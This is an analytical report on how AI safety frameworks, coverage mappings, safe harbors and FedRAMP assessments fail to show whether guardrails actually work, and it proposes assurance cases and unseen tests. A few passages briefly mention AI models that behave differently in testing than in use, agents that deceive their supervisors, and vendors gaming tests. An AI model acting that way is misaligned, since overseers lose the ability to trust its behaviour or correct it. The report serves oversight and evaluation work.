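Companies could have complied with the AI Act without harmonized standards, which are voluntary. But the lack of standards still helped delay the law by a year or more, because lawmakers found that it made compliance more burdensome than expected.

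The European Commission prefers international standards where they fit, but it decided that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't fit the AI Act. The standard's goals and definitions aren't aligned with the quality management system that the Act requires. An organization builds its ISO/IEC 42001 system around its own objectives, while Article 17 requires a system built around the Act, including a strategy for complying with it and procedures for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. A company with no European customers could have an excellent ISO/IEC 42001 system without any such procedures. Certification may help a company prepare for the Act, but it doesn't give the company a presumption of conformity.

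### A rule about what guardrails achieve

The Digital Omnibus also added a very different kind of rule to the AI Act, a ban on certain AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026. It covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as other systems if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it.

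The regulation's introductory text lists possible measures, including refusal training, output filters and guardrails that check prompts. A provider could easily turn this list into a coverage mapping with a tick in every row, but the measures count as adequate only if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. The provider must also allow for foreseeable attempts to get around them.

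This is close to the strongest of the five coverage claims described earlier, that a guardrail works in deployment against people trying to defeat it. The regulation doesn't set an acceptable failure rate, so providers and authorities will probably disagree about what "sufficiently" means. But a provider will struggle to demonstrate anything without test results, and complying with the harmonized standard on quality management can't produce them.

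### Safe harbors in Ohio, Texas and Colorado

Ohio passed the best-known American safe harbor in 2018. It protects a business against lawsuits over a data breach if it has created, maintained and complied with a written cybersecurity program. Choi explains in *NIST's Software Un-Standards* that the program must "reasonably" conform to an industry-recognized framework. The law lists six options, and the first three are NIST publications, including the Cybersecurity Framework.

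The Ohio protection is an affirmative defense, so the business has to prove that it qualifies. An EU company that follows a harmonized standard is better off, because the authority has to prove that the company doesn't comply. But the Ohio defense can defeat a claim even if the breach did serious harm.

Texas's AI law, House Bill 149, took effect on January 1, 2026. It names NIST's profile for generative AI, but following the profile isn't enough to give a company a defense. The company must also have discovered its own violation, for example through an internal review while it was substantially complying with the profile or another recognized framework. A company that first learns of the violation from the state's attorney general can't use this defense.

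Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, included a similar defense. To use it, a company had to find and fix the violation and otherwise comply with NIST's AI framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. The ISO standard that the European Commission found unsuitable could help a defendant in Colorado. But in 2025 the legislature postponed the act's start from February to June 30, 2026. The 2024 wording isn't a reliable guide to the defenses available now.

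The Texas and Colorado provisions require more than Ohio's, because a company has to detect a real failure before it benefits from the framework. That rewards monitoring but doesn't show that the company's controls prevent many failures.

### The case for safe harbors and the case against

American law often requires companies to take "reasonable" care, and a company may not learn what that means until a court decides after an accident. A safe harbor gives the company a target in advance. Choi cites a survey of state laws by Scott Shackelford and colleagues, who found that definitions of reasonable cybersecurity seem to be converging on NIST's framework and the Center for Internet Security's controls. Supporters of safe harbors also argue that protection from lawsuits gives companies a reason to spend on security.

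An invented example shows when this works. A company has a 10% chance each year of a breach that would lead to $1 million in successful lawsuits. A working security program costs $60,000 a year and halves that chance. A paper program costs $10,000 a year and produces documents but doesn't reduce the chance of a breach. The table shows the company's expected yearly cost, including lawsuits, in thousands of dollars. Only the working program qualifies for protection under the strict safe harbor, while both qualify under the lenient one.

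| The company's choice | No safe harbor | Strict safe harbor | Lenient safe harbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Paper program | 10 + 100 = 110 | 10 + 100 = 110 | 10 |
| Working program | 60 + 50 = 110 | 60 | 60 |

Without a safe harbor, doing nothing is cheapest. The strict version makes the working program cheapest, as supporters hope, but the lenient version makes the paper program cheapest. A breach would also cost the company money directly, through lost customers and repairs. Under the lenient version, those losses would have to exceed $1 million per breach before the working program became the better choice.

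The table leaves out the customers, who can't recover their losses under either safe harbor. They suffer half as many breaches with the strict one and as many as before with the lenient one. Whether a safe harbor reduces harm therefore depends largely on whether a court can tell a working program from one that exists only on paper.

Another objection is that a safe harbor freezes the list of controls, because companies have little legal reason to go beyond the named framework when attacks change. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by referring to the latest version of a framework, as Texas does, but even that version may be years behind. Choi gives an earlier example in which NIST invested heavily in detailed standards for the programming language COBOL, but software vendors and buyers came to prefer newer languages such as C.

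### Choi's case against relying on NIST

Choi, a professor of law and computer science at Ohio State University, argues that courts can't use NIST's frameworks to separate good programs from bad ones. The frameworks don't require any particular conduct or set a minimum for compliance. An organization chooses which parts of the Cybersecurity Framework to include in its own target.

One item in the framework's earlier version 1.1 is that an organization should either mitigate newly discovered vulnerabilities or document them as accepted risks. The item refers to three controls in NIST's SP 800-53 for details, on monitoring, risk assessment and repairs. Each control lets the organization set the important number itself, such as how often it checks or how quickly it fixes a flaw. If one company allows itself a week for repairs and another a year, both can claim to follow the framework.

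An Ohio judge could decide that a year isn't "reasonable" conformity, but the judge would then be deciding what reasonable care is, which the safe harbor was supposed to settle. The law would still encourage companies to write down their procedures, but it would give them much less certainty than its supporters promise.

NIST treats its Cybersecurity Framework as a planning tool and resists the idea that anyone can be "compliant" with it. Choi writes that adopting such a framework usually means only that an organization has produced documents to justify what it was already doing. Choi also doubts that failing to follow a NIST framework should count as carelessness, because there is no clear evidence that organizations that don't follow one have worse outcomes.

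NIST spent decades trying the obvious remedy of writing stricter standards. A 1965 law directed the agency to develop uniform federal standards for data processing. In the first ten years it spent nearly four-fifths of its directly appropriated funds on the task and published 27 standards, mostly on simple matters such as punch cards, magnetic tape and codes for states and counties. It issued 97 more in the following decade. Nearly all of these standards have since been withdrawn.

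The narrow standards worked best. NIST could test whether a product encrypted data correctly, and its certification program for encryption was highly successful. Broad standards failed because software projects differ too much. NIST's standard for documenting software, for example, left the decisions to each project, and even people who tried to follow it weren't sure their documentation had improved.

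Choi concludes that today's frameworks are loose mainly because experts don't agree on how to build good software, and that any other agency would face the same problem as NIST. Choi also considers two other explanations. NIST may be holding back to let a new industry experiment, but it has studied software standards for more than half a century and hasn't used revisions of the Cybersecurity Framework to add objective measures. Congress has also told agencies to prefer privately developed standards, but NIST's software standards lacked uniformity before that.

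This is a strong argument against giving legal protection to anyone who adopts a whole framework, but a weaker one against a safe harbor for a few measurable practices. For instance, a court could check whether a company installs security updates within 14 days without settling how to write good software. In another model, the US Food and Drug Administration accepts a manufacturer's use of recognized standards as part of an application to sell a medical device, but can ask for more evidence if those standards don't address a particular danger.

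Choi is more hopeful about AI than about other software, because AI methods are mathematical and NIST could certify standard sets of test data. That would be better than having organizations choose their own measures. But a published test set can lose its value once developers train on it, as may have happened with some of the guard models that Young tested.

There is little evidence on whether laws like Ohio's change what companies do. Critics of the federal law that makes agencies follow NIST's standards point out that security incidents rose by more than 1,120% between the 2006 and 2014 fiscal years. That increase can't show that the law failed, because attacks were increasing anyway and agencies may have become better at noticing and reporting them. To test the effect of Ohio's law, researchers could scan companies' systems from outside and compare how quickly businesses in Ohio and neighboring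 states fixed known flaws before and after 2018. A faster improvement in Ohio would suggest that the safe harbor rewards actual security work as well as paperwork.

### What frontier AI developers have to publish

Three newer state laws apply to companies that build the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

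To comply, the developer has to describe how it incorporates national and international standards, how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does to reduce the risk, and how it uses outside assessors. Saying that it follows NIST's AI framework would cover only the first of these.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the law will apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost them up to $1 million.

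At least in California, these laws share a weakness with the frameworks Choi criticizes, because the developer chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. But the developer has to publish its approach, so outsiders can criticize a lax threshold or point out that it has ignored a strict one. A company that sets its own repair deadline under NIST's Cybersecurity Framework doesn't have to publish that deadline.

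Illinois goes further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. If the auditors only check whether a developer has kept to its own framework, developers that promised less will find it easier to pass.

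## How mappings steer effort

To win a contract, pass an audit or qualify for a safe harbor, a company often has to show a table with few empty rows. That gives it a reason to plan its safety work around the table. A weak control fills a row as well as a strong one, so improving a control already in the table adds nothing to it. If customers and auditors reward filled rows, the team will tend to work on an empty row next, even when strengthening a weak control matters more.

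### Ten hours and two categories

In an invented example, a team has ten hours to make a customer service agent safer. Without that work, the company expects to lose $80,000 a year to unauthorized refunds and $20,000 a year to offensive replies. Every five hours of work on a category halves the loss that remains in it, so the first hours achieve more than later ones. After *h* hours on a category:

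remaining loss = initial loss × 0.5^(h/5)

A basic control takes five hours to build, and the auditor counts a row as filled only when that control exists. The table shows three ways to spend the ten hours, with losses in thousands of dollars.

| Hours on refunds | Hours on replies | Rows filled | Loss from refunds | Loss from replies | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 of 2 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
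| 5 | 5 | 2 of 2 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 0 | 10 | 1 of 2 | 80 | 5 | 85 |

The team can fill both rows only by splitting its ten hours evenly between refunds and replies, which leaves an annual loss of $50,000. Spending all ten hours on refunds leaves $40,000, the lowest possible loss, because the second five hours on refunds prevent $20,000 of loss while the first five on replies prevent only $10,000. Filling the second row therefore raises the coverage ratio from 50% to 100% but costs the company $10,000 a year.

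An even split of effort costs more when the categories are more unequal. If refunds accounted for $60,000 and replies for $40,000, an even split would leave $50,000, and the best possible split would leave about $49,000. If refunds accounted for $95,000 and replies for $5,000, an even split would still leave $50,000, but working only on refunds would leave less than $29,000.

Rows that are easy to fill can do more damage, but only if the team stops early. Suppose the auditor accepts a row after one hour of work, perhaps for a filter with its default settings. The team fills both rows in two hours. If it spends the other eight hours on refunds, about $40,400 of loss remains, close to the best result. If it moves to another project because the table is complete, about $87,000 remains.

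### Theories of misplaced effort

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives a general economic model of this problem, in which workers have several tasks and their employer can measure only some of them. Its main example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

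In the version of the model that fits this case, the burden on a worker depends only on total effort, so a higher reward for one task always draws some attention away from the others. The harder it is to measure the other tasks, the weaker the reward for the measured one should be, and sometimes a fixed wage works best. Similarly, a buyer who can't measure how well guardrails work might do better to ignore filled rows. But that helps only if vendors would do useful work without the reward, which is risky to assume of careless vendors.

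Holmstrom and Milgrom also concluded that employers should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. A company could apply this by having compliance staff maintain the table while a separate team spends all its time testing and improving the controls.

The better-known version of the idea is Goodhart's law, which anthropologist Marilyn Strathern phrased as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the law can take a weak or a strong form. In its model, the measure is M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. Pushing the measure higher eventually stops helping the goal under the weak law and harms it under the strong law.

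Which one applies depends on how common extreme discrepancies between measure and goal are. If the discrepancies follow a bell curve, the candidates with the highest scores are still mostly good. If extreme discrepancies are common enough, the top scorers are mainly those with the most inflated scores. Selecting more narrowly than the top 14% of candidates may then not be justified, even if measure and goal have a correlation of 0.99.

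Buyers who compare vendors will mostly encounter the weak law, because a coverage ratio can't exceed 100% and stops helping them choose once every vendor reports that figure. The strong law can still apply inside a company, as in the ten-hour example, where filling the second row increased the loss.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes four variants of Goodhart's law identified by Manheim and Garrabrant. The causal variant is especially relevant to coverage mappings. Good controls and complete tables may occur together because careful companies have both, but requiring a careless company to complete a table doesn't change how careful it is.

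Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics (LSE) who wrote *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, reached a similar conclusion by studying auditors. According to LSE's *Reforming auditing and risk management to improve governance*, Power found that organizations were changing themselves to become easier to audit. Risk managers concentrated on risks that were easy to audit and ignored those that were hard to audit or that arose from connections between organizations.

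Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, argues that people who repeatedly produce records for auditors come to treat them as facts about performance, even when they know the records leave a lot out. A compliance team could therefore start by filling in a table for a customer and end up using it to judge its organization's safety. Power's explanation doesn't depend on anyone paying for filled rows.

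Sociologists describe the resulting gap as decoupling. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two forms. In policy–practice decoupling, an organization adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out. The hospitals described earlier as symbolic adopters would be an example if they bought security tools and left them unused. In means–ends decoupling, the organization carries out a policy that doesn't achieve its purpose. Bromley and Powell consider the second form more common and more consequential, partly because it often diverts resources from an organization's main goals.

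Audits are much better at finding the first kind of gap. An auditor can discover that a company never switched on a filter, but may pass a filter that runs every day and stops almost nothing. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2024) describes Nestlé's substantial effort to monitor and reduce child labor among its cocoa suppliers. Many years later, the effort still hadn't reduced it by much.

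The same researchers compared social and environmental programs at four multinationals, using 81 interviews and 70 documents. The two companies with more successful programs investigated local conditions and adapted their practices to them. The other two focused on using the same practices everywhere. Four companies are too few to establish a rule, and the researchers judged success from what managers and beneficiaries said. But the finding suggests a drawback of stricter audits, since local variation is hard for an outsider to check.

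*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) makes a related distinction in research on workplace accidents. "Safety work" means activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as risk assessments. The "safety of work" is the prevention of injury. Because prevention is very hard to measure, organizations offer evidence of safety work instead.

In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, Provan and Rae (2020) explained why regulators accept paperwork as a substitute for seeing the work itself. An inspector can't watch every road crew, and even the crew's employer may have to phone the supervisor to find out where it is, but paperwork is always available. Provan had seen 26 pages of instructions for spraying a non-toxic weedkiller.

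Rae and Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for activity that raises people's confidence in a system but couldn't have revealed a problem with it. Microsoft's keyword search for controls, described earlier, comes close. The search can find a file that mentions human approval whether or not the approval step works, so a match is almost no evidence that the step works, but it may still reassure a reader. Other safety work can reveal problems. A penetration test can find a vulnerability even if the company commissioned it only because a customer demanded one.

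These theories call for different remedies. Better audits will help if a table lists controls that don't exist, but more auditing of the same kind won't fix controls that exist but don't work. Rae and Provan also argue that to stay in business, a company has to convince outsiders that it is doing enough for safety. If they are right, a company that gave up its coverage mapping would need another way to reassure customers, and the replacement could be just as uninformative.

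### Evidence that effort moves

The theories are plausible, but there is little evidence that compliance work displaces better safety work. Power (2000) conceded in *The audit society* that many of the book's claims needed more empirical support.

BCG, a consultancy, cites a chief information security officer in banking who said that the security team spent nearly 40% of its time reconciling cybersecurity and regulatory frameworks. This is one person's estimate, and BCG took it from a banking policy group whose members would benefit from lighter regulation. It also doesn't show how much of that time would otherwise have gone to better controls rather than other paperwork.

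The evidence on how safety staff spend their days is better. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that workplace safety professionals concentrated on administrative and social tasks and on demonstrating safety to others. The professionals struggled to do work that changed physical conditions, and often couldn't state an objective for what they were doing. The study didn't measure injuries, so some of those tasks may have prevented accidents indirectly.

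Compliance departments also base their plans on what regulators want. ProSight's *2026 Compliance Survey Report* (2026) surveyed 150 people responsible for compliance in the financial industry. It found that 88% had a clear view of federal regulators' priorities for the next three years, and more than 90% planned to focus on material financial risks. This is weak evidence of distortion, because following regulators is a compliance department's job and those risks may well deserve the attention.

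The most useful study, *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022), examined what organizations do beyond their legal and contractual duties. It surveyed 40 American security professionals, most of them in government, information technology and education. Only ten thought compliance programs protected their organizations adequately from most threats, but 37 said their organizations had added measures they didn't believe any standard required. Together the 40 reported 300 such measures, most often multi-factor authentication.

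These answers count against the strongest version of the displacement theory, in which organizations stop once they have satisfied the auditor. Carbon Black likewise kept writing detection rules for a technique it already covered. But Stevens and colleagues can't show how much more the 40 organizations would have done without mandates. People who find compliance inadequate may also have been more willing to take part, and some participants may have counted a measure as extra when their standard required it.

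Without being asked about breaches, 21 of the 40 participants cited past incidents as a reason for adding controls, and 20 said budget limits were a key factor. One participant said a team with perfect security would lose its budget to someone who needed it more, and another said incidents help security teams get money. Teams did shift effort to weak spots, but often only after an attacker had found them, which is a poor way to manage a risk whose first incident could be a catastrophe.

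The survey also includes several examples of theater that no mandate caused. One organization paid a six-figure sum for intrusion detection systems and left them in storage. Another collected vulnerability reports in a backlog without fixing the vulnerabilities. One participant said purchased threat intelligence gave "the illusion of insight, without forcing meaningful change". Executives bought some of these measures so they could claim to be doing something, a motive that abolishing compliance lists wouldn't remove.

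### Risks that the lists treat thinly

If companies work through a list, its omissions matter as much as its entries. MLCommons's 12 hazard categories, for example, all concern the content of a chatbot's answers. None covers a model that behaves well in tests but differently in use, or one that hides what it is doing from its developers. OWASP's list for agents has a single entry for rogue agents, which covers both agents compromised by an attacker and agents that deceive their supervisors on their own. A vendor could fill this entry with an emergency stop, which helps only after somebody has noticed that the agent is misbehaving.

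Longer lists do better. The MIT repository, for example, has a subdomain for AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones. Shorter lists can also have an innocent reason for leaving such risks out. OWASP writes for people who build applications, and they can do little about how a developer trained the underlying model. But a buyer may wrongly take a complete table for such a list to mean that somebody has dealt with deception.

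Deceptive behavior is also hard to audit, which on Power's account is a reason to expect that it will be neglected. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that agents can't reliably explain their own behavior, so their overseers may not know enough to correct it. Governance could then become formal compliance without real control. Tech Policy Press' *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* compares the problem to US medical device regulation, under which a device could be cleared because it resembled an approved one and then fail in use. A framework that relies on the consistency of a model's outputs has a similar weakness, because a model can be consistently wrong.

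The MIT repository also has few documents that cover harm from interactions between AI systems. These interactions closely resemble the connections between organizations that Power thought auditors missed. Each company maps its own product, so a failure that occurs only when two companies' agents interact may appear in neither company's table.

Sometimes a list corrects a bias that engineers already have. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* argues that governance gets less technical attention than algorithms, although governance is the main cause of failure in real incidents. Eticas bases this on its experience as an auditor and gives no counts. But if Eticas is right, a row for recording who checks a model for discrimination before release could usefully shift effort toward governance.

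It is harder to establish whether spending on AI safety follows the lists. The ProSight survey covered plans in one industry, but not AI budgets by type of risk. Researchers could test for an effect by asking companies how many hours they spent on each category before and after OWASP's August 2026 revision, which ranks excessive agency higher. If hours on excessive agency rose at companies that follow the list but not at similar companies that don't, the list probably caused the change. The change could still be an improvement if the new ranking is closer to the actual risks.

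### The case for mappings

The ten-hour example assumed the team already knew which category mattered more, but many teams don't. Engineers might spend all ten hours on offensive replies because those are embarrassing and easy to demonstrate, and the company would then lose $85,000. A table with an empty row for refunds would push them toward the even split and cut the loss to $50,000. A company that would otherwise have done nothing would see its loss fall from $100,000 to $50,000.

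Power has come to see a similar benefit in accounting. The 2019 article argues that recording values can make them visible and allow an organization to act on them. It cites the cost of patient care, which health economists promoted as a concept but which became a fact hospitals could work with only when accountants recorded it. An empty row headed "human oversight" might do the same for a shared concern that no one is responsible for.

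A common vocabulary also saves work. BCG reports that financial regulators use different words for the same concepts and practices, and that institutions must show compliance with each regulation's exact wording. Even smaller institutions may have two or three regulators, and a large global bank 20 or more. If every regulator accepted one crosswalk, a bank could collect its evidence once for all of them.

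The possible savings are large. If a team of ten spends 40% of its time reconciling frameworks, as in BCG's example, and a good crosswalk halves that, the time left for other work would rise by a third, from the equivalent of six people to eight. This depends on regulators and auditors trusting the crosswalk, and many of its links may be wrong if somebody made them by chaining other tables together. The 40% is evidence for both sides, because frameworks can take up that much time and a mapping is one of the few tools that could reduce it.

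Mappings can also set a minimum standard. One participant in *Above and Beyond* described compliance as "a starting point not a destination", which makes an organization consider controls in many areas, though it often implements them badly. Athanasopoulou and colleagues, who favor experimentation, accept that consistent practices may reduce some of a company's worst effects. A small company without security specialists cannot experiment, and a short list of basic measures may be the best advice it gets.

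Even people who dislike compliance use it to get money. Another participant thought it left the organization exposed to nearly all threats and dismissed it as a way for leaders to cover themselves, but also credited it with making them invest in security. A safety team that can point to an empty row in a mapping and a customer's deadline can argue for money without waiting for an incident to harm someone.

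The clearest examples of real fixes come from Cyber Essentials, the UK scheme that led one large company to find its outdated machines and Cafcass to install security updates promptly. Both fixes followed from requirements that staff could meet only by checking their own systems. A vendor can complete a coverage mapping without anyone at the customer's company checking its systems, so a mapping won't necessarily lead to similar fixes.

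### Telling distortion from a useful minimum

A coverage requirement that sets a useful minimum improves the weakest companies without affecting the best ones, whereas one that distorts effort makes the best ones worse. To tell which is happening, researchers would need data from outside the mapping table, such as how many new harmful prompts get past each company's guardrails before and after a large buyer begins to demand full coverage.

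An average wouldn't be enough, because both effects can happen at once. In the ten-hour example, demanding two filled rows raises a well-informed company's loss from $40,000 to $50,000 and cuts a badly informed company's loss from $85,000 to $50,000. If there are equal numbers of each, the average loss falls from $62,500 to $50,000, although half the companies are worse off. The demand does more harm than good only if fewer than about 22% of the companies are badly informed. A buyer whose suppliers are mostly competent should therefore worry more about distortion than one who deals with many beginners.

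That calculation assumes a well-informed company must take time from refunds to fill the second row. If it can hire someone for another five hours, it can fill the row and keep its better refund control. Whether a mapping distorts effort therefore depends partly on whether the budget grows when the list does.

A company's work records would show whether engineers keep improving a control after its row in the mapping is filled. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns of a "measurement trap", in which organizations count inputs, such as written policies, instead of outcomes. A company has probably fallen into this trap if its engineers regularly stop working on a control once its row is filled, whatever the tests show.

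Another sign is whether a company ever removes ticks from its table. Controls stop working when software changes or attackers adapt, so a company that tests them should sometimes have to remove a tick. A table that has only ever gained ticks suggests that nobody is looking for failures. Companies may have a legal reason not to look. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that better governance produces more detailed evidence that a regulator can use to hold them liable.

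## What would turn a mapping into evidence

A company that wants its coverage mapping to count as evidence can start by replacing the ticks with assurance cases. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In the row for "sensitive information disclosure", for example, an assurance case could replace the tick next to the name of a personal-data filter.

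### One row, rewritten

In this invented example, a shop uses an AI agent to answer customers' questions.

| Part of the case | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | When logged-in customers chat with the agent in English, the filter misses fewer than 2% of replies that contain another customer's phone number, card number or home address |
| Argument | Every reply goes through the filter before the customer sees it, the filter recognizes these three kinds of data, and the test replies resemble what the agent might write |
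| Evidence | An outside tester ran 600 leaking replies through the filter, which missed four |
| Conditions that would defeat the claim | The agent can send emails that skip the filter; the software sends replies unchecked when the filter is slow; customers can get the agent to write numbers as words |
| Remaining risk | About two leaks a year, plus anything outside the claim |

Four misses in 600 is a rate of 0.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2% to 1.7%. The whole interval is below 2%, so the test supports the claim. But suppose all four misses were home addresses, which made up 200 of the 600 cases. The miss rate for addresses is then 2%, with an interval from 0.5% to 5.0%. The company should remove addresses from the claim, or improve the filter and test it on more addresses.

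The company should also choose the threshold before it sees the results. Any filter can pass if somebody picks the threshold afterwards.

The estimate of remaining risk assumes that staff confirmed 300 real leaks that the filter stopped last year. About two more leaks got through if the miss rate was 0.7%, and about five if it was 1.7%. The estimate would be too low if real leaks were harder to recognize than the test cases.

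Each condition that would defeat the claim suggests a check. For example, an engineer can slow the filter down on purpose and see whether the reply goes out anyway. If nobody has run the check, the row should list it as an open question.

### What has to travel with the row

A buyer may read the row months after the test, in a questionnaire that somebody else filled in. These details need to stay attached to it:

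| Detail | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| Version | Agent 4.2 with filter 1.9 |
| Configuration | All three data types switched on; no reply goes out if the filter fails to respond |
| Test set | 600 leaking and 2,000 harmless replies, new to the company |
| Error rates | Misses 0.7% (0.2% to 1.7%); false alarms 0.6% (0.3% to 1.0%) |
| Tester | An outside firm that the shop pays |
| Date | September 14, 2026 |
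| Known failures | Addresses that the agent splits across several messages |
| Events that void the result | A new underlying model, language or way of sending messages, or any change to the filter's settings |

The last entry matters most for AI systems, because a vendor can replace the model overnight. Software can compare the running version with the one recorded in the row and remove the claim when they differ. A time limit is cruder but easier to enforce. FedRAMP (2026), the US government program that vets cloud services for federal agencies, requires providers applying for certification to show a status that they have checked within the previous seven days.

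*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* proposes a similar record that links each control back to the laws and standards that call for it and forward to the evidence. It also keeps legal and measured risk ratings separate, so a good test result can't cancel a system's legal classification as high-risk. The design is conceptual and can't guarantee that the linked evidence is any good.

A dishonest vendor could make up every entry in the table, but a buyer can expose a false miss rate by repeating the test. A buyer can't check a tick this way because it is too vague to be proved false.

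### Checking the map against incidents

Testers look for the failures they can think of, and incidents can reveal others. To check a mapping, a reviewer collects a year's incidents from the company's own records and from public collections such as the AI Incident Database. For each one, the reviewer asks whether the table had a category for it, whether the category had a control, and whether the control was on. An invented review of 40 incidents might find this:

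| Finding | Incidents | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No category fits | 6 | Extend the list |
| The category has no control | 10 | Decide whether it needs one |
| The control was off or not connected | 9 | Correct the settings |
| The control was on and failed | 15 | Improve the control |

In this example, 24 of the 40 incidents happened in categories with a tick.

The reviewer should use the list as it stood before the incidents. List owners add categories after well-known failures, so the newest edition will nearly always fit last year's incidents better than next year's. It also helps to describe each incident in plain words before looking at the categories, and to allow "none" as an answer. Otherwise the reviewer will be tempted to put every strange case in the nearest category.

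A control's catch rate can't be calculated from incidents, because an attack that the control stops rarely becomes one. The 15 failures could be out of 20 attempts or 20,000. Some harms also go unnoticed, such as a leak the affected customer never hears about. A year without "no category" incidents is therefore only weak evidence that the list is complete.

FedRAMP created one of its rules in response to an incident. In 2025 it sent cloud providers messages about an emergency directive from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. According to FedRAMP (2026), the messages "systematically failed to reach" providers because of poorly maintained inboxes and ticketing systems. FedRAMP then required every provider to keep a working security inbox and began testing the inboxes every quarter.

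The requirement took effect on January 5, 2026, with a grace period until July 1. FedRAMP's *Testing Readiness* (2026) reports that in March, 80% of 635 services responded to the first test. Roughly 130 services were formally required to respond but didn't. In the same exercise, 91% of respondents said they had met a separate requirement on secure configuration, but that figure is based only on the providers' own reports.

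In July, when providers could lose their certification for failing the test, 652 services responded and ten didn't. The threat probably helped, but practice and the four follow-up emails FedRAMP sent to those that hadn't replied may have helped too. The test shows that someone at most of these services answers FedRAMP's emails, but not whether they would act on an urgent warning.

### Testing with unseen cases

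To test the personal-data filter, a tester can add records of fictional customers to a copy of the shop's database and try to make the agent reveal them. If a fictional customer's phone number appears in a reply to somebody else, that is unambiguously a leak, and no real customer is exposed. The tester should write the prompts after the company has settled on a version, and include harmless requests, such as customers asking for their own address, to measure false alarms.

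A vendor can learn from the results even if it never sees the test cases. Suppose a filter's true miss rate is 2%. Its chance of catching all 200 cases in a test is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. If the vendor submits 20 versions that are no better, each to a fresh set of 200 cases, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 30%. The row should state how many versions the vendor submitted, or the buyer may see only the luckiest one. The tester also needs to replace any case it reveals to the vendor.

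Ordinary requests and deliberate attacks need separate results, because a miss rate that pools them would describe neither. A random sample of realistic requests can give a miss rate for daily use. For skilled attackers, the time they need to succeed is more informative than a miss rate.

Unseen tests are the most direct way to find out whether a control works, provided that the tester can report a bad result without harming their own interests. But even a good test shows only how the tested version performed on that date.

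### FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP is trying to replace dated descriptions with evidence that software collects continuously. *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025) describes the older route, Rev5, in which a provider writes a security plan explaining how it implements controls from NIST's SP 800-53, and an outside assessor checks the controls. The plan often runs from 800 to more than 1,000 pages. FedRAMP describes Rev5 as a point-in-time assessment based mainly on "filed paperwork".

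FedRAMP announced the new route, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025. It said most of the assessment for simple cloud services could be automated if providers no longer had to write a narrative for every control. Providers instead demonstrate Key Security Indicators, which are security capabilities such as limiting network traffic. The first pilot had seven indicators, divided into 51 items, and its goal was to check at least 80% of the requirements automatically.

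FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) uses a firewall to illustrate the evidence required. The provider first documents that its firewall rules block certain traffic. It then verifies that the rules are in place, and finally validates that the firewall is blocking the traffic, for instance by measuring what gets through. Assessors have to examine the firewall itself and can't rely on documents or screenshots. A vendor that reported on a guardrail this way would have to show separately that the guardrail is on and that it works.

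An independent assessor must review every indicator each year in all classes except the entry-level Class A. For Class C, roughly the old "moderate" level, providers also need at least two automated ways to validate each indicator, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity's Platform as Class C Certified* (2026).

The program is still small. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* counts 26 complete submissions to the first pilot, 13 of which staff reviewed before it ended in September 2025. The second pilot, which ran until March 2026, had 14 qualifying submissions. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, reports that by November 3 eight products had full certifications and nearly 100 had begun the process. Seven of the eight are in Class A, where providers can rely on an assessment under another security framework. The eighth, from the AI search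 company Perplexity, is the only one in a class that requires independent assessment of every indicator.

The pilots showed that providers can submit automated evidence and that reviewers can use it, although its quality in the first pilot ranged from extremely high to "terribly confusing". FedRAMP also concluded that the approach improves security, but its recap gives no incident figures to support this. Researchers could test this by comparing incidents at similar services on the two routes, once 20x has enough data.

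One weakness is that providers largely choose their own measures. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* page says that it doesn't mandate specific numbers in most cases and is "intentionally vague" about what providers should do. This makes sense for services that differ a lot, but it lets a provider pick a flattering measure. One item in the first pilot read "Have denial of service protection", meaning protection against floods of traffic that knock a service offline. A provider could show that it has bought such protection, but showing that its service stayed online during a simulated attack would be much better evidence.

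FedRAMP (2026) reports that assessors in the second pilot were unsure how deeply and broadly to test. Until FedRAMP settles this, two certificates of the same class may rest on very different amounts of testing.

The new scheme also still includes a coverage mapping. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists related SP 800-53 controls for each indicator. On October 13, FedRAMP added eight controls to the list for cybersecurity training, which made the indicator look broader but did not itself provide any training.

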